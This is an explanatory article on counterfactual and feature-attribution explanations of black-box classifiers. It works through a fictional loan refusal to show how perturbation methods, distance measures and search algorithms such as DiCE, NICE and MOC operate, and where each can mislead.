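# Counterfactual explanations of black-box classifiers: how changing the inputs works and where it misleads

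## Explaining a classifier's decision by changing its inputs

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Most modern classifiers learn from past cases, and what they learn is often too complicated for a person to read. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 adjustable weights. One way to explain a decision without reading the program is to change something about the case, run the program again, and report how the output changes. "If your income had been higher, we would have approved the loan" is an explanation of this kind.

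### One refused loan

Suppose that a woman applies to a bank for a loan of £12,000. She earns £30,000 a year, has spent three years in her job and has a temporary contract. Each of these four facts is a feature, meaning one input variable of the classifier. From the four values the classifier computes a predicted probability that she will repay, and for her it comes out at 0.30. The bank lends only to applicants with a probability above 0.5, so it turns her down. (The figures are fictional.)

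Statisticians often convert a probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Her probability of 0.30 gives log-odds of ln(0.30/0.70), or about −0.85. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero, so at this bank positive log-odds mean a loan and negative log-odds mean a refusal. Log-odds are useful because some classifiers compute them as a sum with one term for each feature, which makes the effect of changing a single feature easy to state.

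The inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to the other form its decision boundary. With two features, one could draw the boundary as a line on a chart, with refusals on one side and loans on the other. With four features, the boundary is a surface in four-dimensional space, which nobody can draw, but it still separates refusals from loans.

The position of the boundary depends partly on the bank. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) distinguish a model's prediction from the decision an organisation makes with it. A lender may accept a fairly high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. If our bank lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, the applicant would get her loan without any change in her circumstances or her predicted probability.

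Suppose that someone wants to explain the refusal but has only black-box access to the classifier. As Robnik-Šikonja (2018) describes in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, the explainer can obtain the model's prediction for any set of input values but does not know the function that produces it. The explainer makes a perturbation, a deliberate change to one or more feature values, and observes the effect on the prediction. Because this procedure requires only the model's predictions, it works on any classifier. Here are three runs for our applicant in which only the income differs.

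| Income entered | Predicted probability of repayment | Log-odds | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (her real income) | 0.30 | −0.85 | refuse |
| £40,000 | 0.44 | −0.25 | refuse |
| £45,000 | 0.51 | 0.05 | lend |

Somewhere between £40,000 and £45,000 the application crosses the decision boundary. A few more runs would find the place.

### Three answers to "why was I refused?"

The bank could answer with a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction: "Your income lowered your predicted probability of repayment by 0.20, and the size of the loan lowered it by 0.05." Each contribution is measured against a baseline, often the prediction the model would give if the feature's value were unknown.

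Attributions are popular and show which features weighed heavily in a prediction, but they are less good at explaining a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features in her rejection. She still cannot tell whether changing one would have been enough, whether she would have had to change both, or whether even that would have failed. A feature can also have a large attribution without affecting the decision. If a short employment record lowers someone's probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the effect on the prediction is large, but a bank with a threshold of 0.5 lends to him either way. Fernández-Loría and colleagues concede that the designers of attribution methods only promised to explain predictions.

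A counterfactual explanation gives the reason for a decision by describing a changed input that receives a different class: "If your income had been £45,000, we would have approved the loan." Wachter and colleagues, who use nearly this example, define it as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same.

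Their wording draws heavily on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when C happens in the possible worlds most like ours among those where A happens. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) applies this to classifiers by treating every possible input as a world and the distance between two inputs as a measure of how dissimilar their worlds are. Lewis starts from a supposition and asks what follows, whereas someone explaining a loan refusal starts from the outcome the applicant wanted and looks for the nearest input that produces it. Wachter and colleagues use an optimisation routine for this search.

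A counterfactual can be judged on its validity, minimality, sparsity and plausibility. It is valid if the model, when run on the changed input, returns the intended class. Minimality is how close the change is to the smallest one that would have worked. In our example, an income of roughly £44,200 would have been enough, so £45,000 is nearly minimal, whereas £90,000 would be valid but the applicant would learn little from it about how near she was. Sparsity is how few features change, here just one. Plausibility is whether the changed input resembles cases that occur in the data. Plenty of people earn £45,000 on a temporary contract, but an 18-year-old with twenty years in the same job would be implausible.

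One decision can have many true counterfactuals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a card payment that a fraud system flags. The payment came from abroad and was made at a casino, which was unusual for this customer. Changing either fact alone, so that the payment came from the cardholder's own country or was not made at a casino, would have led the system to let it through. A customer who is given only one of these explanations can't tell that someone chose it over the other.

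The bank's remaining option is a semi-factual, a changed input that moves the prediction but leaves the class the same: "Even if your income had been £40,000, we would still have refused the loan." Lemaire, Guyomard and colleagues (2023), in *Viewing the process of generating counterfactuals as a source of knowledge*, give a similar example in which an extra $5,000 would have brought the applicant closer to acceptance. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, focus more on how convincing the explanation is. They require only that the outcome stay the same, and they consider an explanation better when it describes a larger change, so "even if you trebled your income" is better than "even if you doubled it".

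The choice between a counterfactual and a semi-factual affects what people believe. Aryal and Keane recount an experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne (2002), who gave people matched stories, such as one about a man named Philip who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People saw Philip's choice of dessert as more of a cause when they read that he would have been fine with a different one, and as less of a cause when they read that he would have had the reaction even with a banana split. Seeing it as less of a cause is correct in Philip's case, because both desserts contained the ice cream he was allergic to.

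The semi-factual about £40,000 is true, but it could lead our loan applicant to conclude wrongly that income hardly matters. In that run, her predicted probability rose from 0.30 to 0.44. She would not find this out if the bank told her only the decision.

### The model and the world

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) distinguished explanations at the model level, which describe how a model reaches its predictions, from explanations at the domain level, which describe how the features actually relate to the outcome. A few runs of a bank's classifier can support the model-level claim that it gives higher probabilities to people with higher incomes. But no number of runs can establish the domain-level claim that a higher income makes people more likely to repay, because the classifier may be wrong.

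An explanation of a wrong model can therefore be correct. In a footnote, Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a person is trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" is a true statement about the believer, but it is worthless as a guide to whom to trust. Similarly, if a bank's classifier relied on dates of birth, "if your birthday had been in January, we would have approved the loan" would be a correct explanation. It would also be useful to the applicant, because it would give her grounds for a complaint.

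Robnik-Šikonja states that whether an explanation is correct does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. He adds that the true causal relationships are usually hidden, except in artificial problems where researchers defined them, so in practice explanation methods deal with the model. He also reports that more accurate models have tended to yield better explanations. This gives some hope to people who want to use a model to learn about the world, but a model can predict well for years by relying on a coincidence in its data.

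Counterfactual statements about a model are easier to check than most, because a classifier can be rerun with one thing changed and history can't. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe, one can change the inputs and see what the classifier outputs, and this need not reveal anything about causes outside the computer.

### What a tested counterfactual establishes

Once someone has entered £45,000 and seen the classifier return 0.51, they have confirmed the counterfactual about our applicant without needing a theory of how the model works. They have confirmed it only for her loan amount, her contract and her three years in the job, and only for the version of the classifier that the bank was using that day. Much of the criticism of counterfactual explanations is about further conclusions that people draw from them, which this test does not confirm.

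An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches how the model behaves. A statement about a single input that someone has already run is almost certain to be faithful, but a broader statement about the model may not be. Researchers check for this by running the model on more inputs and comparing the results with the explanation.

A learned model is not guaranteed to treat nearby inputs alike. An applicant told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will assume that £50,000 would be too, and for income she is probably right. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a hypothetical model that favours people with two to four years in their current job and marks down those with five or more. An applicant who responds to a refusal by staying in her job could pass the four-year mark and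 end up no better off. They also describe a model in which extra debt hurts applicants on low incomes and helps those on higher ones. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of another. Asher and colleagues make a related point about two applicants who both earn €50,000, noting that what a bank truthfully tells one at the start of a promising career may be false of one who is retired on a fixed income.

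People may also infer that the features in the explanation are the only ones that matter. Asher and colleagues describe a woman whose bank truthfully tells her that she would have got her loan if she earned €100,000 a year instead of €50,000. It could also be true that she would have got it on her actual salary if she had been a man. The bank's explanation would still be accurate, but it would leave out what she most needs to know, which is that the decision depended on her gender.

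The same thing happens in the law-school network of Wachter and colleagues, a trained model whose inputs were a student's race, earlier grades and score on the law school entrance exam. For each of five students, they looked for the smallest change that would bring the predicted grade to the average. In the sparsest set of answers, the counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score, while those for the two black students changed both the exam score and their race, to white. All five predictions came from the same network, so a white student who saw only his own explanation might well have wrongly concluded that race played no part in its predictions. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race alone is not evidence that it doesn't.

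The most tempting mistake is to assume that changing an input in real life will have the same effect as changing it in the model. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no causal model. It treats the variables as independent, so income can rise while everything else stays the same, which rarely happens in real life. Barocas and colleagues point out that a person who raises her income by moving to a better-paid job also resets her length of employment, which the lender may count against her and may never have mentioned. Our applicant could find a job at £45,000, reapply with zero years in it, and be refused again, even though the bank's original explanation was true.

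## Measuring how a prediction shifts when one feature is changed or hidden

When a bank tells an applicant "your income lowered your predicted probability of repayment by 0.20," it is comparing its prediction for her with the one it would have made without knowing her income. The classifier can't produce that second prediction directly because it needs a value for income. The explanation method has to construct it, and the size of the attribution depends on how it does so.

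### Setting a value and hiding it

A second applicant at the same bank, a man with a high income, has a predicted probability of 0.80. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose this version of the classifier takes income only as low, medium or high. With his other details unchanged, the probability is 0.60 for a medium income and 0.30 for a low one.

Each of these runs sets his income to one other value. If his income were low, his predicted probability would fall by 0.50, and he would lose the loan because the bank's threshold is 0.5. Counterfactuals and semi-factuals both come from runs of this kind. The book chapter *Correlation Analysis in Classifiers* also uses them, trying the possible values of one input at a time to find one that raises the probability of a chosen class. The chapter emphasizes "lever variables", the inputs that someone could act on.

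To hide the applicant's income, the explainer estimates what the model would predict if it were unknown. A single run can't give this prediction, so the explainer averages the model's predictions over the incomes he might have had. The average is 0.55, which is 0.25 below his actual prediction.

Hiding a feature and changing it are easy to confuse. Suppose an applicant's predicted probability of getting a loan is 0.80 with his high income, 0.55 with his income hidden, and 0.30 with a low income. If he hears that his high income raised the probability by 0.25, he might subtract 0.25 from 0.80 and wrongly conclude that he would have got the loan on any income.

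Many explanation methods work by hiding features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 that simulate the removal of features, and compares the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one judges a factor by what happens in its absence. Removing a feature is hard in practice because most models need a value for every feature. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that only a few classifiers can handle an unknown value directly.

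### The procedure, step by step

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a method in 2008 that is called EXPLAIN in Robnik-Šikonja's software. It records the model's prediction for the real case, then replaces one feature's value with each of its possible values in turn, keeping the other features fixed, and queries the model each time. It averages these predictions, weighting each by the share of cases in the data that have that value, and subtracts the average from the original prediction.

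Suppose that 20% of the bank's applicants have high incomes, 50% medium and 30% low.

| Income entered | Prediction | Frequency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| high (his real income) | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| medium | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| low | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| hidden | | | 0.55 |

The prediction difference is the model's output with a feature's value known minus its output with that value hidden, here 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. A positive difference means the value raised the probability of the class in question. For someone with a low income and the same other details, the prediction with income hidden is still 0.55, so the difference is 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25.

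The average includes the applicant's real income, so the prediction difference shrinks when that income is common. If 90% of applicants had high incomes and 5% each had medium and low ones, the hidden-feature prediction would be 0.765 and the prediction difference only 0.035, even though the classifier would react to a low income exactly as before. A small prediction difference can therefore mean either that the model hardly uses the feature or that the applicant's value is very common.

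A numerical feature such as income has too many possible values to try them all, so the procedure divides the range into intervals. It runs the classifier on the midpoint of each interval and weights the resulting prediction by the share of cases in that interval.

The procedure needs few queries because it never changes two features together. If a classifier has four features with two, three, four and five values or intervals, the explainer needs one query for the real case and at most 14 more, whereas trying every combination would take 120. But changing one feature at a time goes wrong when either of two features would have been enough for the prediction, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) point out in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*.

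Robnik-Šikonja demonstrates the procedure on Titanic passenger data, using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The model gave one adult man travelling first class a 0.32 probability of survival. His sex lowered that probability, his first-class ticket raised it, and being an adult made little difference. The ticket raised his probability less than it did for first-class passengers on average. This can happen because the explainer holds each passenger's other details fixed, so the same value can produce different shifts for different people. When the software summarises a whole model, it averages positive and negative shifts separately so that they don't cancel out.

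Also in 2008, Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine's *Contact personalization using a score understanding method* presented a similar method and applied it to customer management in telecommunications. The two methods differ in several ways, but according to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, both subtract the average prediction across perturbations of a feature from the original prediction.

### Three scales for the same shift

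Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko describe three ways to express the gap between 0.80 and 0.55. The difference of probabilities is the plain subtraction, 0.25.

The information difference uses logarithms to base 2. If a class has probability p, then −log₂ p is the amount of information, in bits, needed to learn that the class is the true one. This is one bit at p = 0.5 and two bits at p = 0.25. Learning that our applicant will repay takes 0.86 bits when his income is hidden and 0.32 bits when it is known. The information difference is log₂ 0.80 − log₂ 0.55, or about 0.54 bits.

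The weight of evidence is the difference in log-odds, again to base 2. Here it is log₂(0.80/0.20) − log₂(0.55/0.45) = 2.00 − 0.29 ≈ 1.71 bits. (With natural logarithms it would be 1.19.) The explainer averages the probabilities before taking logarithms. Averaging the log-odds instead would give about 1.67 bits.

Here are all three scales for three people who differ only in income.

| Income | Difference of probabilities | Information difference (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
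|---|---|---|---|
| high | +0.25 | +0.54 | +1.71 |
| medium | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.30 |
| low | −0.25 | −0.87 | −1.51 |

The difference of probabilities is the easiest to explain to an applicant, and the bank can compare it with the distance to its threshold. It is the only one of the three measures that the software offers for models that predict a quantity, such as a price, instead of a class. However, it can hide large proportional changes near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 both count as 0.10, although the second cuts the predicted risk of default from 11% to 1%.

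The information difference is useful when someone cares about one class and wants to know how much a feature value helps to establish it. But the answer depends heavily on which class that is. For the rise from 0.89 to 0.99, the information difference is only 0.15 bits if the class is "will repay" and −3.46 bits if it is "will default".

Weight of evidence avoids this because, when there are two classes, it has the same size for both but opposite signs. It then equals the information difference for one class minus that for the other, which for our applicant is 0.54 − (−1.17) = 1.71. It also distinguishes the two rises of 0.10, giving 0.58 bits for the first and 3.61 bits for the second.

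Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko recommend weight of evidence, and the software lists it first. Besides its symmetry, it has the advantage that independent pieces of evidence add up. A fact that triples the odds of repayment contributes 1.58 bits whether the applicant's probability of repayment started at 0.10 or 0.80. In naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies odds in this way, hiding a feature removes one term from the sum. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues later built an explanation method on weight of evidence in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, after surveying what philosophers and social scientists have written about how people explain things.

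A probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the software applies a Laplace correction, which moves probabilities away from 0 and 1. In its usual form for two classes, the correction replaces p with (pN + 1)/(N + 2), where N is a number of cases. A prediction of 1 then has log-odds of about 6.7 bits if N is 100 and about 10 bits if N is 1,000. If a classifier often returns 0 or 1, the largest contributions on the chart will partly reflect the choice of N.

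### What to put in place of the hidden value

Weighting by frequency is one of many ways to hide a feature. Covert and colleagues list more than ten, and the choice matters even in our small example.

| What replaces the high income | Prediction with income hidden | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| all three incomes, weighted by frequency | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| all three incomes, weighted equally | 0.57 | 0.23 |
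| a fixed baseline of medium | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| a fixed baseline of low | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| incomes typical of people with his other details | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| the other two incomes only, weighted by frequency | 0.49 | 0.31 |

All of these shifts are calculated correctly. An explainer who weights incomes by frequency compares the applicant with someone whose income is drawn at random from the bank's applicants. Štrumbelj and Kononenko weight all values equally (a uniform distribution) to avoid assuming that some values matter more than others. Explanations made this way do not change when the mix of applicants changes, but an income that almost nobody has counts for as much as an ordinary one.

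Hiding a feature by replacing it with a fixed baseline value is the same as changing it to that value. If the baseline is a medium income, the result shows only how our applicant compares with a medium earner. Methods for images often use a fixed baseline, replacing the hidden pixels with zeros or grey. Zero is a poor choice for a loan application, since the classifier would treat an income of £0 as extreme poverty. Covert and colleagues note that zeros work differently if the developers trained the model to recognise them as missing values. Robnik-Šikonja's software has a related option, which enters a missing-value marker and relies on the model's own handling of missing values. The result shows how the model treats incomplete forms, and a bank's model might well score them lower.

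The fifth row of the table uses values conditional on the other features. Suppose that among people who, like our applicant, have a permanent contract and twelve years in their job, half have high incomes, 40% medium and 10% low. The hidden-feature prediction is then 0.67, because his other details already suggest that he earns well. The shift of 0.13 measures what his income adds to what the bank could have guessed from those details.

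Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, though they concede that it is hard to compute. It can also conceal what a model relies on. Suppose the application form asks for both income and income tax paid, and the classifier uses only income. Anyone who knows the tax can work out the income, so hiding income conditionally barely changes the prediction, and the only feature the classifier uses gets a score near zero. Plain frequencies are better for finding out whether a classifier depends on income, even though they will pair some incomes with tax bills that don't match.

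There is some confusion about which version Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) classes their method as conditional, which fits their definition, the expected prediction given the values of the other features. But in the calculation they approximate the conditional probabilities with plain frequencies, as *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) notes. The difference matters for images, where neighbouring pixels largely determine one another, and later image methods do use conditional probabilities. These methods also tend to hide whole patches, because a good neural network should hardly change its prediction when a single pixel is unknown.

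The last row leaves out the applicant's real income and averages over the other two. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a classifier's responses to perturbed inputs, chooses replacements for categorical values in tabular data this way. This tests what the classifier would predict if his income were anything but high. Covert and colleagues object that this does not fully remove the feature, because the replacements still depend on the hidden value. In our example, leaving out the real income also takes the prediction below the bank's threshold, while weighting all three incomes by frequency does not.

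### How the choice of intervals affects the answer

For numerical features, the explainer must also set where each interval begins and ends. A single query at the midpoint represents everyone in the interval, which works well if the prediction changes smoothly across the interval but badly if the prediction jumps.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.30 for incomes below £41,000 and 0.70 for incomes above. For the interval from £20,000 to £60,000, the explainer queries the classifier at the midpoint, £40,000, and gets 0.30 for the whole group. If the explainer moves the upper end to £64,000, the midpoint becomes £42,000 and the query returns 0.70. If half of all applicants fall in the interval either way, the prediction with income hidden rises by 0.20 even though the model has not changed.

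That case is deliberately extreme, but a decision tree's predictions do jump at particular values. By default, Robnik-Šikonja's software picks the intervals with an algorithm that scores how well a feature separates the classes in the data. The model's predictions may jump at other values. An explainer can check for this with little computation by moving the cut-points or using more intervals, and seeing whether the prediction difference stays roughly the same.

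## Searching for the smallest change that alters the decision

With a single feature such as income, a few runs of the classifier are enough to find the decision boundary. With many features, the explainer must choose which ones to change and by how much. Twenty features with ten possible values each make 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to test, so counterfactual methods have to search without testing them all.

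Let x be the applicant's real input, x′ a changed input, and d(x, x′) the distance between them. The task is to find the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) among all the inputs that the classifier puts in the target class. For a refused applicant, the target class is approved loans.

### An objective with two terms

Wachter and colleagues turn the requirement that x′ reach the target class into a penalty for missing a target score. Their method looks for the x′ that minimises

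λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input and y′ is the target score. The squared term is zero when the two are equal and grows quickly as they move apart. The distance term keeps x′ close to the real case. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance term.

An early version of their paper tries several distances. In the form that Brennan gives in a blog post, the distance is a sum with one term for each feature j:

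d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a feature varies in the data. It is the median of the gaps between each case and the feature's median. For five people earning £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000, the gaps are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000, and the MAD is £10,000. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about £69,000, nearly all of it due to the £200,000 income. Dividing by the MAD puts pounds, years and exam marks on a common scale, and a few extreme cases hardly affect that scale.

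The refused applicant from the first section shows what λ does. Her log-odds are −0.85, and they rise by 0.06 for every extra £1,000 of income. Suppose that only her income can change, that its MAD is £10,000, and that the target is log-odds of zero, the decision boundary.

| λ | Income that minimises the objective | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30,278 | −0.833 |
| 10 | £42,778 | −0.083 |
| 100 | £44,028 | −0.008 |
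| 1,000 | £44,153 | −0.001 |

When λ is small, the sum of distance and penalty is lowest when her income barely changes. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. In this example, the score gets close enough but the bank still refuses. All four incomes fall just short of the boundary at £44,167, because the last few pounds would always add more to the distance than they would take off the penalty. The explainer can avoid this by aiming slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.05 and λ at 100, the answer is £44,861 and the bank lends. Someone should still run the final answer through the classifier before giving it to the applicant.

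### How the choice of distance changes the answer

Suppose the applicant can also ask for a smaller loan. Each £1,000 off the £12,000 she requested raises her log-odds by 0.10, and loan amounts have a MAD of £4,000. She needs another 0.85 in log-odds and can get it from either feature or both. Here is the nearest approved application under each of four definitions of distance.

| Distance | Income | Loan |
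|---|---|---|
| changes in pounds, added up | £30,000 | £3,500 |
| straight-line (Euclidean) distance in pounds | £33,750 | £5,750 |
| changes divided by MAD, added up | £44,170 | £12,000 |
| straight-line distance after dividing by MAD | £39,810 | £9,380 |

All four answers are valid, and each is the smallest possible change by its own measure. She would borrow much less under one, earn much more under another, and do some of both under the other two.

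When distance is the sum of the changes (Manhattan or L1 distance), the nearest answer puts the whole change into whichever feature gives the most log-odds per unit of distance. That is the loan if changes are measured in pounds, but income if they are measured in MADs, where income gives 0.60 and the loan 0.40. Euclidean distance squares each change, which penalizes large changes more heavily, so the nearest answer spreads the change across both features. Wachter and colleagues therefore switched to L1 distance when they wanted short explanations. On a diabetes dataset, where they looked for inputs with a risk score of 0.5, two of the three answers they print change only the woman's insulin level. One woman, for example, would have scored 0.51 with a level of 154.3.

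Scaling the features changed the counterfactual for their law-school network, which used real data. For a student with an entrance exam score of 30.5 and a grade-point average of 3.3, they looked for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. With unscaled Euclidean distance, the exam score rose only to 31.2 while the grade-point average rose to 4.4, above the usual American maximum of 4.0. One grade point counted the same as one exam mark, although grade points vary far less between students. After they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the nearest input had an exam score of 33.0 and the same grade-point average as the student.

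Scaling by the data also makes an applicant's explanation depend on the bank's other customers, so it can change even if the applicant and the classifier stay the same. If the bank started to attract people who wanted larger loans, the MAD of loan amounts might rise from £4,000 to £6,000. A change of one MAD in either income or loan would then shift the log-odds by 0.60. If distance is the sum of the scaled changes, earning £14,170 more, borrowing £8,500 less and any mixture of the two just large enough to alter the decision would be equally near. At a MAD of £8,000, borrowing less would be the single nearest change.

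### Methods of search and the access they need

Wachter and colleagues search by gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error on fixed data, whereas the search for a counterfactual leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. Each step computes the gradient, which is how fast the objective changes with each feature, and moves the input in the direction that lowers the objective. The search can stop at a point that is better than everything nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random inputs and keep the best result.

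To compute a gradient directly, the software that produces the explanation needs access to the model's internals, though the applicant does not. Without that access, the software can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly and querying the model again. Neither approach helps much with decision trees, because their predictions stay constant between cut-points and then jump.

Gradient descent also treats every feature as a continuous number. The law-school data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as −0.65 and 2.02. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search with race held at 0, then at 1, and keeping the result closer to the original input. This takes two runs for one yes-or-no feature, but ten such features would need 1,024.

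In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost published a search method for text that needs only the model's score. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, describe it, the search removes each word of a document in turn and records the new score. It then combines the most promising removal with each of the other words, and continues until some set of removals changes the class. Suppose a filter gives an email a spam score of 0.9, and removing "prize" lowers this to 0.6, more than any other word does. The search next removes "prize" together with "free", then "prize" together with "claim", and keeps trying combinations until the score falls below the filter's threshold. Finally, it tests all the smaller sets within the one it has found, so that the explanation contains no unnecessary words. A greedy search like this is fast, but it can miss words that have little effect unless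 they are removed together.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended the procedure to other kinds of data by setting a feature to a default value, such as the average, instead of deleting it. They also let the explainer assign each change a penalty, so that the search looks for the largest change in score per unit of penalty. If a model predicts that a man is at high risk of a heart attack, an infinite penalty on changing his sex steers the search towards his daily habits. They tested the basic search on a model that used Facebook users' Likes across 10,822 pages to predict whether they were over 50. The search found one explanation for each of 500 users in about 15 seconds on a laptop.

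Another approach starts from real cases. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the *Journal of Statistical Software* about an R package of the same name, describes two such methods. One of them, WhatIf, returns the most similar case in the data that the model puts in a different class. It needs only the data and the model's classifications, and the case it returns is known to be possible because it occurred. But that case may differ from the applicant in almost every feature.

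NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations) shortens that answer. It finds the most similar case that has the other class and that the model classified correctly, then copies that case's values into the applicant's record one at a time. In each round it keeps the change that scores best on a reward for closeness, sparsity or plausibility, and it stops as soon as the class changes. Suppose the nearest approved customer earns £46,000, borrowed £10,000 and has a permanent contract. Copying only the £46,000 into our applicant's record gives log-odds of 0.11, so NICE could stop there and report the higher income. This explanation is valid and changes one feature, but it overshoots the boundary by almost £2,000 because NICE can only use the neighbour's values. If no partial copy works, NICE copies the whole neighbour, so it always finds a valid answer if a suitable neighbour exists.

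None of these searches proves that its answer is the nearest one possible. For tree ensembles, such as random forests, a proof is feasible. Every tree splits the inputs at fixed cut-points, so together the trees divide the space of inputs into a finite number of boxes, and the prediction is the same everywhere inside a box. An integer-programming solver can represent the choice of one leaf in each tree, require those choices to fit together and produce the target class, and minimise the distance. It can rule out whole groups of boxes without visiting each one. This requires the full structure of every tree, and it may take a long time for a large forest. (In additive models, exact search is much simpler.)

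Dandl and colleagues describe a quicker method for random forests, called feature tweaking. For each tree that does not predict the desired class, it finds the smallest change to the input that would switch that tree's prediction. It keeps the changes that also switch the forest's prediction and returns the smallest of them. This method can miss the smallest change that alters the forest's decision. If all the trees vote to refuse, more than half of them have to switch, and a change designed to switch one tree will switch enough of the others only by chance.

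### One refusal, many correct explanations

Ties like the one between income and loan size happen only by numerical coincidence. A decision can have many explanations even without a tie, because every point on the decision boundary can be reached by a change that alters the decision, and people disagree about which changes are small.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give examples from Lending Club, an online lending platform. They trained a model with 12 features to predict default, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. For one refused loan of $28,000, they list the six sets of features that would reverse the decision if changed to their averages, leaving out sets with unnecessary members. One set contains only the size of the loan. The other five all contain annual income and at least one other feature, such as credit score or length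 of credit history. A second refused loan has 15 such sets.

The number of explanations depends on what the explainer substitutes for the real values. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced each feature with the value they would expect for an approved applicant whose other details were similar, the first loan had one explanation instead of six: the applicant's income was $32,568 less than expected. The loan was $16,122 larger than average but only $123 larger than expected for a similar approved applicant, so its size no longer counted as a reason for refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that averages may suit an investor who wants to know why a loan is a bad investment, while comparisons with similar approved applicants may suit the person who was refused.

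Some methods return several answers at once so that the recipient can choose. The best known is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives the full objective, which extends the two-term objective to a set of k answers. It adds the average prediction error of the answers to λ₁ times their average distance from the real case, then subtracts λ₂ times their diversity.

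DiCE measures diversity with a determinantal point process, which gives higher scores to sets whose members differ more from one another. It puts the similarities between all pairs of answers in a square table and calculates the table's determinant. For two answers with similarity s, where 1 means identical, the determinant is 1 − s². Two answers that recommend incomes of £45,000 and £45,100 might have a similarity of 0.99 and score only 0.02. "Earn more" and "borrow less" might have a similarity of 0.2 and score 0.96. A larger λ₂ gives the applicant more varied options, but some of them will be further from her present situation.

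### Five criteria for a good counterfactual

Comparing methods on validity, minimality, sparsity and plausibility requires exact definitions. Dandl and colleagues give formulas for most of these. They score validity as zero if the prediction falls in the desired range, and otherwise as the gap between the prediction and the nearest acceptable one. They measure sparsity by the number of features that differ from the original, and plausibility by the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real case, or to the nearest few.

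They measure proximity, the distance between the counterfactual and the original, rather than minimality. Judging minimality would also require knowing the smallest distance that could have changed the decision, which usually takes an exact search. They use the Gower distance, which divides a change in a numerical feature by that feature's full range in the data, counts any change in a categorical feature as 1, and averages over all the features. A change of category therefore adds a lot to the distance. Moving our applicant from a temporary to a permanent contract would count as much as moving her from the lowest income in the bank's records to the highest.

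Actionability is the remaining criterion. A counterfactual is actionable if it leaves alone the features a person can't change, such as country of birth, and keeps the others within a feasible range. The explainer has to supply these limits because the classifier has no information about them. Someone checking a model for discrimination would want to drop this criterion, since a search that always holds race fixed can't show whether race affected the decision.

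The criteria can conflict. A nearby input tends to get a similar prediction, so staying close makes it harder to reach the target class, and moving towards typical cases often means changing more features. MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), another method in the R package, therefore treats the criteria separately instead of combining them into one score. It keeps a population of candidate inputs, mixes and mutates their values at random, and favours those that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility and better on at least one of them. The search uses only the model's predictions and the data.

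Dandl and colleagues demonstrate MOC on a German bank customer to whom a random forest gave a 38.2% probability of being a good credit risk. They searched for changes that would raise the probability to at least 60% without altering age or length of employment. MOC returned 53 candidates, of which 22 reached the target. All 22 reduced the amount of credit. One lowered it from 12,680 to 7,460 and changed nothing else, which raised the probability to 67.8%.

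### Comparisons of the methods

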